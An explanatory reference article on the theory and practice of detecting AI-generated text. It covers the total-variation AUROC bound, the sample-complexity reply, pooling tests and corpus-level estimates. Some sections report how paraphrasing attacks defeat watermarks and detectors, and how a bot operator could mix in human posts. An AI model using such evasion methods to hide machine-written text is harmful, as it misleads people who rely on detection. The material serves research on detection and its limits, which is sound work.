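# "On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection": the ICML 2024 position paper and its argument

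## What did the paper claim, and which result was it answering?

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argued that it is possible to tell from writing alone whether a person or a language model produced it, as long as the two kinds of writing differ at all and there is enough text to examine. They were replying to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, in which Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), another group at the University of Maryland, proved that even the best possible detector approaches guesswork as AI writing becomes statistically closer to human writing. The two results are compatible, although they seem opposed, and much of the dispute is about how much text is available in practice.

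### How to measure a detector

In both papers, a detector is a rule that scores a text and classifies it as AI-generated if the score reaches a threshold. A crude detector might flag every essay that contains a certain stock phrase. If the phrase occurs in 30% of AI essays and 10% of human essays, the detector's true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts it correctly flags, is 30%. Its false positive rate (FPR), the share of human texts it wrongly flags, is 10%, which in a school would mean accusing 10% of the students who wrote their own essays.

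Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other, so researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human text, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. With the phrase detector, 27% of random pairs have the phrase in the AI essay but not in the human essay, and another 66% are ties, so the AUROC is 0.27 + 0.66/2 = 0.60.

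Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the AI and human distributions give to any one set of texts, so it does not depend on the detector. A TV of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. If the essays above differed only in how often the phrase occurs, the set with the largest difference would be the essays containing it, and TV would be 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

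Developers can raise TV with a watermark, a statistical pattern they put into a model's output so that they can recognise the text later. In the scheme that Sadasivan and colleagues attacked most thoroughly, the model favours words from a "green list" that changes with the preceding word. A detector counts the green words, which should be unusually common in watermarked text.

### The theorem

For any detector whatever, Sadasivan and colleagues proved that

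AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts from the set of texts that score at or above a fixed threshold. The TPR is the probability of this set under the AI distribution, and the FPR is its probability under the human distribution. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities over all sets, so the TPR can exceed the FPR by at most TV, whatever the scoring rule. The TPR also cannot exceed 1.

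The ROC curve plots the TPR (vertical) against the FPR (horizontal) as the threshold moves, and the AUROC is the area under it. The curve cannot rise above a line that starts at height TV, climbs at 45 degrees and turns flat when it reaches 1. The whole square has area 1, and the part above the line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. That triangle has area (1 − TV)²/2, so the AUROC is at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula above.

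With a TV of 0.1, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. The inequality between the true and false positive rates is more useful to anyone who has to act on a detector's verdict. If a university is willing to falsely accuse 1% of its honest students, no detector can catch more than 1% + 10% = 11% of the AI essays.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
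| 0.05 | 0.549 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

An AUROC of 0.875 looks respectable, but at a 1% FPR it is compatible with missing half of all AI texts.

These figures are ceilings, and the best detector for a given pair of distributions may fall short of them. In the phrase example, TV is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.68, but no detector can score above 0.60 because the phrase is the only clue. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that the ceiling can be reached in some cases. In their construction, with a TV of 0.1, a tenth of AI texts would never be written by a human, a tenth of human texts would never be written by the model, and the remaining texts are equally likely to come from either.

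They also addressed a technical loophole. Word choices on a computer depend on a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long stream of numbers that only looks random. A model might therefore be able to produce far fewer texts than its stated probabilities suggest, and its TV from human writing could be large for that reason alone. They proved a further theorem for detectors that run in polynomial time (roughly, a feasible amount of computing). If the generator is cryptographically sound, such detectors can gain only a negligible advantage from its lack of true randomness.

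### From theorem to forecast

The theorem holds for any two distributions, including the output of a model trained to imitate one person and that person's own writing. It doesn't involve progress in AI, so the conclusion that detection will get harder also requires the assumption that better models have a smaller total variation distance from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues stated this assumption as fact in the first version of the paper, posted in March 2023, and offered two kinds of evidence for it in later versions.

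In one experiment, a simulation, the researchers trained small neural networks of an older type, called LSTMs, on synthetic text. In the other, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019. In both experiments, the more capable models tended to produce text closer to the text they were imitating. Total variation distance (TV) can't be measured directly over real passages, because there are far too many possible passages and their probabilities under human writing are unknown. For the GPT-2 comparison, the researchers therefore sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups of words and compared sequences of groups.

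Collapsing the vocabulary into groups can hide differences between passages but cannot create them. Two clearly different passages become identical if their words fall into the same groups in the same order. Sampling error aside, the measured distance is therefore a lower bound on the true distance, which may stay the same even if the bound falls from one model to the next. The evidence is suggestive for GPT-2, but a sceptic might fairly reply that it seems a stretch to infer a trend for 2026 from a family whose largest model has 1.5 billion parameters.

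Modern chatbots also differ from GPT-2 in kind, because developers train them further on human ratings of their answers. Other researchers have objected that this training, along with common ways of choosing the next word, makes their output quite unlike any particular person's writing. Sadasivan and colleagues answered that most public models are not built to be stealthy, and that adversaries get better at evading detection as models advance. That is plausible, but it concerns what a determined evader could do with a strong model, and leaves open whether ordinary AI text is becoming more like human text.

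### What paraphrasing did to real detectors

Most of the paper is experimental. Sadasivan and colleagues tested paraphrasing attacks, which use a machine to reword AI text so that detectors miss it, mostly on news-style passages of about 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). For the green-list watermark, the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. On the same measure, OpenAI's largest trained detector for GPT-2 text fell from 100% to 60%. Detectors that search a database of a model's past outputs for close matches fell from 100% accuracy to below 60%. The rewording did little harm to the prose. Human raters gave high marks to 89% of one set of paraphrases for grammar and quality, and to 70% for preserving the content.

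In a later test, altering text from Meta's Llama-2-13B cut the detection rate of a different watermark from 98.8% to 26.4%. The rate for MAGE, a trained detector, fell only from 45.7% to 42.1%, but MAGE had already missed more than half of the unaltered texts.

These attacks support the theorem less than they seem to, because they beat particular detectors and the theorem concerns the best possible one. For example, paraphrasing lowered the AUROC of DetectGPT, which looks for statistical traces of a model's word choices, from 0.965 to 0.252. That is well below chance, which means that DetectGPT usually scored the paraphrased AI texts as more human than the human ones. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.748 on those passages. By the theorem, that requires a TV of at least 0.29, so the paraphrases were still some distance from human writing. An attacker could, however, adapt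 to the reversal.

Sadasivan and colleagues changed their wording more than their mathematics over successive versions. In the first version, they included a section of "impossibility results" and warned that the best detector "performs only marginally better than a random classifier" against a sufficiently advanced model. In the latest version, they keep the same inequality but write of the "hardness" of detection, call the theorem unsurprising, and say that more advanced models "can potentially lead to smaller TV distances". They softened the forecast but still call existing detectors unreliable in practical scenarios.

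### The reply

Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the inequality and derived it again by a slightly different route. They argued that the conclusion drawn from it is too conservative because it treats detection as a judgement on one sample, such as a sentence or a post. In their example, someone investigating whether a Twitter account is a bot can collect many of its posts and judge them together, and the TV between collections is larger than the TV between single posts. At a TV of 0.1, the ceiling for one post is about 0.6, but it rises towards 1 as posts accumulate, at a rate that their sample-complexity theorem is meant to describe.

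"On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection" claimed that detection is feasible unless the distributions of human and AI text are exactly the same. The closer the distributions, the more text a detector needs, and the paper granted that collecting a very large amount could be costly. It suggested better watermarks to reduce the amount needed. It acknowledged that paraphrasing lowers detection rates, as it did in the paper's own test, and that someone would have to design detectors that can take in many samples at once. It also cited evidence that existing detectors wrongly flag the work of non-native English writers.

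The strength of the claim varies within the preprint. A highlighted "key message" states that detection "should be always possible" because one can always gather more samples, but the abstract uses "almost always" and the conclusion "most of the settings". It can be proved that some finite number of independent samples is enough for any total variation distance above zero. Whether anyone can obtain that many from one source is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a busy social media account and a single job application.

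The preprint appeared in April 2023, within weeks of the paper it answered, and the authors revised it in June and October. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published its version in July 2024 (*Proceedings of Machine Learning Research*, volume 235, pages 6093–6115). The title gained the prefix "Position:", which the conference uses for papers that argue for a viewpoint. The label fits the broad claim about whether detection is feasible better than it fits the theorems and experiments, although the authors had said their main observation follows from standard results in information theory.

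The conference abstract of *Position* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) rephrases the preprint's claim but keeps its substance. Detection is now "consistently feasible" except when the distributions are indistinguishable. The abstract also replaces the preprint's wording about collecting more samples with a reference to the quantity of text, "either through sample size or sequence length". This change matters because one longer essay is much easier to get than several separate essays, but its sentences depend on one another in a way that unrelated posts may not.

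In their response, Sadasivan and colleagues did not contest that independent samples help. They objected that sentences in a document are correlated, so a detector that errs on one may well err on the next. They also argued that a teacher cannot reasonably ask a student for several versions of an essay to test where it came from, and that a bot's operator could mix human posts with AI ones.

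## Why do more samples make detection easier, and how many are needed?

The argument starts from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics. A detector can make two mistakes, flagging a human text or missing an AI text. For any detector at any threshold, the rates of these two mistakes add up to at least 1 − TV. This is because the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, and the miss rate is 1 minus the true positive rate.

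The likelihood-ratio detector always reaches this minimum. It compares the text's probability under both distributions and picks the source more likely to have produced it, so it flags exactly the set of texts whose AI probability exceeds its human probability by the most. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, expresses this result as an average error rate of ½(1 − TV) for the ideal detector when half of all texts come from AI.

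Suppose that 55% of an AI's social media posts end with a question, that 45% of human posts do, and that the posts differ in no other way. The TV for a single post, δ, is then 0.1. The best detector flags posts that end with a question, so it flags 45% of human posts and misses 45% of AI posts. These two error rates add up to 0.9, or 1 − δ. The detector's AUROC is 0.55, which is hardly better than guessing.

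### From one post to many

Chakraborty and colleagues treat all n posts from an account as a single observation. If the posts are independent samples, the probability of a collection is the product of the probabilities of its posts. Le Cam's lemma also applies to collections, with δ replaced by the TV distance between the two distributions of collections.

In the example, an AI account averages 55 questions in 100 posts and a human account averages 45, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A detector that flags every account with more than 50 questions wrongly flags about 13% of human accounts and misses about 18% of AI accounts. The TV rises from 0.1 for one post to 0.68 for 100 posts. The AUROC is about 0.92 at 100 posts and reaches 0.99 at about 270.

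Detection improves because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only with the square root of n. At 400 posts, the gap is 40 questions and the standard deviation is about 10. The gap, δn, must be at least a few times √n, so the number of posts needed grows roughly as 1/δ². With shares of 50.5% and 49.5% (δ = 0.01), reaching an AUROC of 0.99 would take about 27,000 posts.

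Even an AUROC of 0.99 leaves a fair number of errors. With 270 posts per account and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would still miss about a sixth of the AI accounts. Catching 99% of them at the same false positive rate would take about 540 posts per account.

The upper bound on AUROC that Sadasivan and colleagues proved still holds here if we use the TV for whole collections instead of single posts. Schnell therefore finds no contradiction between the two theorems. One describes what happens as two distributions move closer together, and the other describes how much additional samples help detection when some difference remains.

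### Chernoff information

For independent samples, the TV between collections tends to 1 at an exponential rate:

TV for n samples = 1 − exp(−nC + o(n)).

Here C is the Chernoff information, and o(n) stands for corrections that become negligible relative to n as n grows. C is calculated from a sum over all texts. Each term is a text's AI probability raised to the power α, times its human probability raised to the power 1 − α, where α is the value between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest. C is minus the natural logarithm of this smallest sum. In the example, the best α is ½, the sum is 2√(0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 0.995, and C is about 0.005. In the long run, the ideal detector's error halves with about every 138 extra posts.

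The o(n) term can be ignored only in the long run. At 100 posts, leaving it out would give a TV of 0.39, when the true value is 0.68. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024) make the general point in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* that such asymptotic results offer no concrete guarantees for finite samples. Determining how many posts are enough requires a bound that holds at every n.

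### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues is meant to supply one. For the ideal detector to reach an AUROC of A, the theorem asks for

n = Ω((1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − A)))

samples, where Ω means "grows at least as fast as", ignoring constant factors. The proof doesn't use the Chernoff information. It works by counting.

By the definition of TV, some set of texts has probability p under the human distribution and p + δ under the AI distribution. In the example, this is the set of posts that end with a question, and p is 0.45. If we take n samples from one source, the number that fall in the set averages pn for a human source and (p + δ)n for an AI source. A natural rule is therefore to flag the source as AI if the count exceeds the midpoint, (p + δ/2)n.

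For the rule to fail, the count must stray from its average by at least nδ/2. The Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how often counts of independent events stray that far, puts the probability of each mistake at no more than exp(−nδ²/2). Adding the two mistakes together gives

TV for n samples ≥ 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²/2).

The last step converts TV into AUROC. The proof takes the AUROC of the ideal detector to be 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is the same as 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Substituting the bound on TV gives an AUROC of at least 1 − 2 exp(−nδ²). Setting this to A and solving for n yields

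n ≥ (1/δ²) ln(2/(1 − A)).

For δ = 0.1 and A = 0.99, the formula gives 530 posts, about twice the 270 that the example needs. At δ = 0.01, it gives about 53,000. The paper is interested in watermarks because they can reduce the number of posts needed. If a watermark widened the gap in the example to 60% against 40%, about 65 posts would be enough for an AUROC of 0.99.

### Is the number a requirement?

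The theorem and its proof contain two slips. The corrections below and the counts in the worked example are this reference's own work and do not come from a published critique.

The theorem presents the number of samples as a requirement, but the proof shows only that this many are enough. Suppose that 10% of AI posts contain a phrase that humans never write, and that the posts are otherwise alike, so δ is again 0.1. A single appearance of the phrase shows that an account is AI, so the detector has to guess only if none of the n posts contains it. For an AI account, this happens with probability 0.9ⁿ. The AUROC is therefore 1 − 0.9ⁿ/2, which reaches 0.99 at 38 posts.

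The gap between 38 and 530 does not by itself refute the theorem, because Ω ignores constant factors, but the growth rate does. If only 1% of AI posts contain the phrase, δ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the number of posts needed rises from 38 to 390. That is about a tenfold increase, whereas a requirement of order 1/δ² would increase a hundredfold.

The Hellinger divergence determines the number of samples needed, up to constant factors. It is the sum, over all texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of a text's two probabilities. Pensia and colleagues describe it as a known result that the required number is proportional to 1 over this divergence when the two sources are equally likely. They also analyse a case just like the phrase example, where an event has probability ε under one distribution and never happens under the other, and find that the number of samples grows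 as 1/ε. The divergence is about 0.010 in the question example and 0.103 in the phrase example, although δ is the same in both.

TV does not distinguish the two cases because it "does not tensorise" (*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, 2026), meaning that the TV for one sample isn't enough to work out the TV for n samples. But it does limit the number of samples needed to between the order of 1/δ and the order of 1/δ², because the Hellinger divergence lies between δ² and 2δ, according to an inequality in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022).

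The 1/δ² figure is therefore a worst case, and AI text with a few distinctive patterns could be detected from far fewer samples. Later work has nevertheless repeated the figure as a requirement. For example, *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) cites the paper as demonstrating that reliable detection "requires" on the order of 1/δ² independent samples.

### What can the ideal detector count on?

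The other slip is in the conversion from TV to AUROC. The formula 1/2 + TV − TV²/2 is an upper bound, but the proof uses it as the AUROC that the ideal detector achieves for every pair of distributions. For a single post in the question example, the formula gives 0.595, but no detector can achieve an AUROC above 0.55.

The confusion seems to come from Le Cam's lemma. The likelihood-ratio detector reaches the minimum sum of errors for every pair of distributions, but only at one particular threshold, while AUROC depends on all thresholds. The upper bound on AUROC holds with equality only if the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by the full TV at every false positive rate up to 1 − TV. Sadasivan and colleagues had constructed a special AI distribution for which this happens. Chakraborty and colleagues argued that the construction was unnecessary because the bound is tight for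 any pair, but this is true only of Le Cam's bound, not the AUROC bound.

The area under the ideal detector's ROC curve is at least 1/2 + TV/2. The slope of the best possible ROC curve at each point is the likelihood ratio there, as Liu (2021) explains in *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve*. This ratio falls as the threshold loosens, so the curve gets flatter. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) lists this concave shape among the curve's general properties. The curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right and passes through Le Cam's point, where the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by exactly TV. A concave curve cannot dip below the straight lines that connect these three points, and the area under those lines is 1/2 + TV/2.

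| Posts in the question example | TV | Lowest possible AUROC at this TV | Actual AUROC | Highest possible AUROC at this TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 270 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

With the guaranteed value in place of the upper bound, the proof gives an AUROC of at least 1 − exp(−nδ²/2), and the count becomes

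n ≥ (2/δ²) ln(1/(1 − A)),

or about 921 samples for the example. At 530 samples, the repaired proof guarantees an AUROC of only 0.93. The paper's conclusion survives, since the number is still finite for every δ above zero and still grows as 1/δ² at worst.

A collection of 530 samples is enough, although the paper's proof does not establish this. AUROC is the chance of picking out the AI collection when shown one collection of n samples from each source. Let B be the sum, over all possible texts, of √(AI probability × human probability). The ideal detector confuses the two collections with probability at most B²ⁿ/2, and B² is at most 1 − δ². The AUROC is therefore at least 1 − (1 − δ²)ⁿ/2, which reaches 0.99 at about 390 samples when δ = 0.1, whatever the two distributions are.

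At the other extreme, 19 samples are enough for the special distribution of Sadasivan and colleagues. No pair of distributions with δ = 0.1 can reach 0.99 with fewer. So if we know only that δ is 0.1, the number of samples needed could be anywhere from 19 to about 390.

### When sentences depend on one another

All of these counts assume independent samples. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that sentences are correlated, and this correlation makes each further sentence less informative. If a writer who has just asked a question is likely to ask another, the second question is weaker evidence than it would be in an independent sample.

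Chakraborty and colleagues address dependence in Theorem 2 by dividing a text into independent blocks, such as passages on different topics. Sentences in the same block may depend on one another. A number ρ between 0 and 1 measures the strength of this dependence. The expected value of the next sentence is ρ times the average of the earlier ones plus (1 − ρ) times its usual expected value. They suggest thinking of this as an average of meanings, but the proof counts sentences, so it makes more sense to give a sentence the value 1 if it falls in the chosen set and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a human writer ends 45% of sentences with a question mark and has just done so four times in a row. With ρ = 0.1, the probability that the next sentence also ends with one is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 51%.

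Suppose block j has c_j sentences and dependence strength ρ_j, and let D be the sum of (c_j − 1)ρ_j over all the blocks. Theorem 2 then asks for

n = Ω((1/δ²) ln(1/(1 − A)) + D/δ + √((D/δ³) ln(1/(1 − A)))).

If ρ is zero, D is zero and the formula reduces to Theorem 1. The proof repeats the counting argument but uses a different bound, published by Amit Dhurandhar in 2013, on how far the count can stray from its average. With independent samples, the margin between the average count and the halfway mark is nδ/2. Dependence reduces the margin in the new bound to nδ/2 − D, and the bound applies only if this is positive.

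The difficulty, again by this reference's own check, is that D grows with the length of the text. With blocks of five sentences and ρ = 0.1, each block adds 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 to D, so D is 0.08n for a text of n sentences. With δ = 0.1, the margin before subtracting D is 0.05n. D is larger than this margin at any length, so the condition always fails and the theorem gives no guarantee. The paper's derivation solves for n as if D were fixed. One term in its explicit solution is 2D/δ, which here equals 1.6n, so the formula requires n to be larger than 1.6n, which is impossible.

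With weaker dependence (ρ = 0.05), the condition holds and the bound applies, but the paper's method gives about 16,700 sentences, compared with 530 from Theorem 1.

This is a weakness of the bound, and detection may still be easy. A detector could keep only one sentence from each block. These sentences would be independent because the blocks are, so Theorem 1 would apply if each still had a δ of 0.1. If the 55% and 45% in the running example referred to sentences, about 270 blocks, or 1,350 sentences in total, would give an AUROC of 0.99, however strong the dependence within each block. The ideal detector, which uses every sentence, would do at least as well.

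This argument assumes that the blocks are independent, which is more plausible for posts written months apart than for paragraphs of one essay. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) instead treats a text of n tokens as carrying as much evidence as a fixed fraction of n independent tokens. Extrapolating from results at 200 tokens, it estimates that its detector would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of machine text at a false positive rate of 5%. The estimate assumes that the fraction stays the same as the text gets longer, but it may shrink if some habit or topic runs through the whole text.

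According to Schnell, a longer text cannot make the ideal detector worse, because the detector can ignore the added text. But added text does not always increase the separation between the sources, and the error is guaranteed to approach zero only under further assumptions about how human and machine texts differ as they get longer. In the question example, even with independent posts, the TV is still 0.1 at two posts and starts to rise only at the third.

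If posts are dependent, the best possible AUROC may never rise. Suppose that 55% of AI accounts end every post with a question and the other 45% never do, while among human accounts the shares are reversed. For a single post, δ is 0.1, as in the original example. But an account's later posts add no information to its first, so the best possible AUROC is still 0.55 after 10,000 posts.

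## Do experiments on real text bear the argument out?

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their argument on news articles from the XSum dataset and Wikipedia paragraphs from SQuAD. They took 500 human passages from each dataset, gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each passage, and used its continuations as the AI texts. For some tests they also generated text with GPT-3.5 Turbo and several versions of Meta's Llama. Throughout, detection improved with more text, as the theory predicts, but two of the most striking figures probably overstate the effect.

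### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, the researchers counted how often word sequences occurred in the human and AI passages. They estimated TV from these frequencies and converted it into an AUROC for the best possible detector. This AUROC rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for sequences of six words. They also trained three simple classifiers on word frequencies, which did better on longer passages.

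In the experiment closest to Theorem 1, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two passages from the same source instead of one.

The researchers then tried ready-made detectors, two from OpenAI and a commercial one called ZeroGPT. (The paper's abstract lists GPTZero, a different product, but the body describes and cites ZeroGPT.) On text from GPT-3.5 and Llama, AUROC rose from around 0.5 for the shortest extracts to around 0.9 for the longest. Rewording the AI passages with an open-source paraphraser called Parrot lowered the score of OpenAI's larger detector by about 15 points, but the detector still performed better on longer passages.

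Two more experiments use no AI text. One separates positive from negative film reviews on IMDb, and the other separates fake from real news. For the film reviews, the estimated best AUROC from single words was 0.585, while simple classifiers scored above 0.8 on whole reviews and above 0.7 on shortened ones. For the news articles, the AUROC rose from about 0.60 to 0.90. A paragraph carries more evidence than a word in most text classification, so these results don't show whether AI text differs from human text.

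### How much of the improvement is real?

The calculations in this subsection are this reference's own.

If the passages average 200 words, 500 of them contain roughly 100,000 six-word sequences, most of which will occur only once. A sequence that appears in one set but not the other adds to the estimated TV, even if it is absent by chance.

Suppose there are ten million possible sequences, all equally likely, and two sets of human passages each contain 100,000 of them. Only about 1% of the sequences in one set will also appear in the other, so the estimated TV will be about 0.99 and the estimated AUROC almost 1, even though the two sources are identical. Real phrases are not equally likely, so the sets would share more of the common ones, but both estimates would still be too high.

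Some of the rise from 0.58 to 0.97 may be genuine, because a six-word sequence includes all the information in its first word. To find out, one could run the same calculation on two sets of human passages and see how far the human–AI curve rises above the human–human one, but the paper reports no such control. Schnell points out that human writing has no single distribution, since it varies with genre, age, education and native language. A control using different groups of writers would therefore also show how much people's writing differs.

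The jump from 0.73 to 0.97 with a second passage is larger than the theory can explain. If a detector's scores for human and AI text follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.73 puts the two averages about 0.87 standard deviations apart. Adding the scores of two independent passages multiplies this gap by √2, which raises the AUROC to only 0.81. Reaching 0.97 would take nine or ten passages.

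Scores whose distributions have other shapes can do somewhat better, but only up to a point. A detector with an AUROC of 0.73 picks the wrong passage in 27% of human–AI pairs. For an ideal detector, this error is half the overlap between the probability distributions for the two possible orders, human first or AI first, so the overlap is 0.54. Adding a second independent passage from each source leaves an overlap of at least 0.54², or 0.29, and an error of at least 14.6%. So if 0.73 was the best AUROC possible with one passage from each source, two could not raise it above about 0.85.

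Something else must have contributed. The classifier for single passages may have been far from ideal, and the one for pairs may have had much more training data. The same passages may also have appeared in both training and testing. There are 124,750 ways to pair up 500 passages. If the researchers made the pairs before dividing them into training and test sets, a test pair would often contain passages that the classifier had been trained on in other pairs. It could then have relied on their vocabulary instead of learning how AI text differs. Chakraborty and colleagues say that they used 30% of the paired data, but not how they kept the training and test passages separate.

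The ready-made detectors avoid this problem because the researchers did not train them on these passages. But if each AI passage still began with its 50-token prompt, the shortest extracts would have been identical for both sources, and no detector could have achieved an AUROC above 0.5 on them. Part of the improvement would then come from longer extracts including AI-written text. If scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.9 means catching only about 30% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%.

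### Length and accuracy on current models

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the effect of length has held up. *How Short Is Too Short?* tested detectors on encyclopedia, news and review text, along with AI versions generated by two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. One of the detectors, Binoculars, compares how predictable a text is under two language models. Another uses the average probability a language model gives each token. The table shows true positive rates at a nominal false positive rate of 5%.

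| Tokens | Binoculars | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 20.8% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 36.3% |

The study had to set a separate threshold for each length because scores averaged over fewer tokens vary more. A Binoculars threshold set for 200 tokens wrongly flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens. The false positive rate also depended on the type of text. At 50 tokens, a single threshold for the second detector flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages but only 0.8% of human news passages.

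Detectors can do much better on full-length documents. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 benchmarks, in a collection averaging 751 words per document. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Of 9,687 human-written documents in English, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini flagged one.

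The true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, so these results imply a TV of about 0.97 or more for single documents in this collection. That is far above the 0.1 in Chakraborty and colleagues' example. One document is usually enough to detect unedited AI writing of this length.

One of the authors works at Pangram, but others have also found low error rates. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and on texts from recent models, and neither made a mistake. With only 200 human texts, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909. Originality.ai, another commercial service, caught more AI text but also flagged more human text.

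Results vary widely between detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents from an editing service, each pair containing a manuscript by a non-native English writer and its professionally edited version. False positive rates on human-written text ranged from 0% to 100%. The same edits raised the AI scores from some detectors and lowered those from others.

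Partly AI-written text is harder to classify, and even to define. On a smaller sample, Gemini 4 Carbon correctly labelled the prose of 79% of texts in which AI had written up or edited a person's ideas. Some of these edits were very light. In one benchmark, the lightest version changed a median of 2% of the words. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but counting the label "mixed" as well made false positives much more common.

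### Testing several texts from one source

Pooling remains useful when the texts are short or the detector is weak, but it needs care. A rule that flags an account as soon as one post looks like AI will eventually flag almost everyone. With a false positive rate of 1% per post and independent errors, it would wrongly flag 63% of human accounts within 100 posts.

*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) presents a test that avoids this. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time the source publishes a text, an ordinary detector scores that text and a randomly drawn text known to be human. The test bets on the difference between the two scores in advance, using what it has learned from earlier rounds. If the source's average score matches that of the human texts, the stake has no tendency to grow, and the chance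 that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The test can therefore declare the source to be AI when the stake reaches 20, no matter how long the monitoring has lasted.

Human sources also differ from one another. A conventional two-sample test, such as the one in *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024), checks whether two sets of texts come from the same distribution, so with enough text it could detect a difference between two people's writing. In their main experiments, Chen and Wang count a difference in average scores as evidence only if it exceeds a small tolerance.

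The researchers tried the method on news about the 2024 Olympics and imitations by three Google models. When they gave the test the correct allowance in advance, the best detectors identified an AI source after about 100 texts on average, and the false positive rate stayed below the chosen limit. When they estimated the test's settings from the first few texts, it typically needed about 300, and some detectors exceeded the limit. Simpler tests on batches of 25 texts usually found the AI source in the first batch, but they could also exceed the limit.

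These experiments are closer to the social media example than anything in the 2023 paper. But the streams were artificial, made of texts drawn from a pool of separate articles. A real account's posts may depend on one another, which would weaken the guarantee that AI sources are eventually found.

### Estimating the AI share of a whole corpus

Some studies estimate how much AI text a large collection contains, without judging any single text. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, ICML 2024) did this for peer reviews at four AI conferences and estimated that language models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text.

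The earlier example, in which 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts end with a question, shows why this can work. If AI writes a tenth of the posts on a site, 46% of all posts there end with a question. Someone who knows the two rates can work back from 46% to the AI share, with a standard error of about one percentage point if there are 250,000 independent posts. Random variation averages out over the collection, but nobody can judge a single post with confidence, because a post that ends with a question has only a 12% chance of being AI and one that doesn't has an 8% chance. The posts can also come from any number of authors, whereas Theorem 1 needs all n samples to share a source.

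Liang and colleagues used adjectives to estimate how much of the text in conference peer reviews was AI-generated. In reviews for ICLR 2024, a sentence was about 35 times as likely to contain "meticulous" as in earlier reviews. The researchers measured how often each adjective appeared in sentences from older human reviews and from reviews they had generated with AI, then calculated which mixture of the two would make the new reviews most probable. On test collections with a known AI share, the estimates were off by less than 2.4 percentage points. They also tested detectors that classify texts one by one, and the best of these was off by up to 11.2 points.

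More text does not remove systematic errors. In the example, if human writers began ending 46% of their posts with a question, the calculation would give an AI share of 10% on a site with no AI posts. The method therefore has to be checked against known human text, as Liang and colleagues did. For reviews written before ChatGPT, their method gave an AI share of 1.6% at ICLR, 1.9% at NeurIPS and 2.4% at CoRL. Afterwards the figures were 10.6%, 9.1% and 6.5%. Reviews for *Nature* and its sister journals showed no significant rise. The highest estimate was 16.9% at EMNLP, but there is no earlier figure from that conference for comparison.

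This makes the general increase fairly convincing, although human reviewers may have picked up some of the same vocabulary from reading AI text. The percentages refer to sentences, so they don't show how many reviewers had AI write the whole review. Light proofreading with ChatGPT barely changed the estimates, but prose that ChatGPT expanded from a reviewer's outline counted as AI text.

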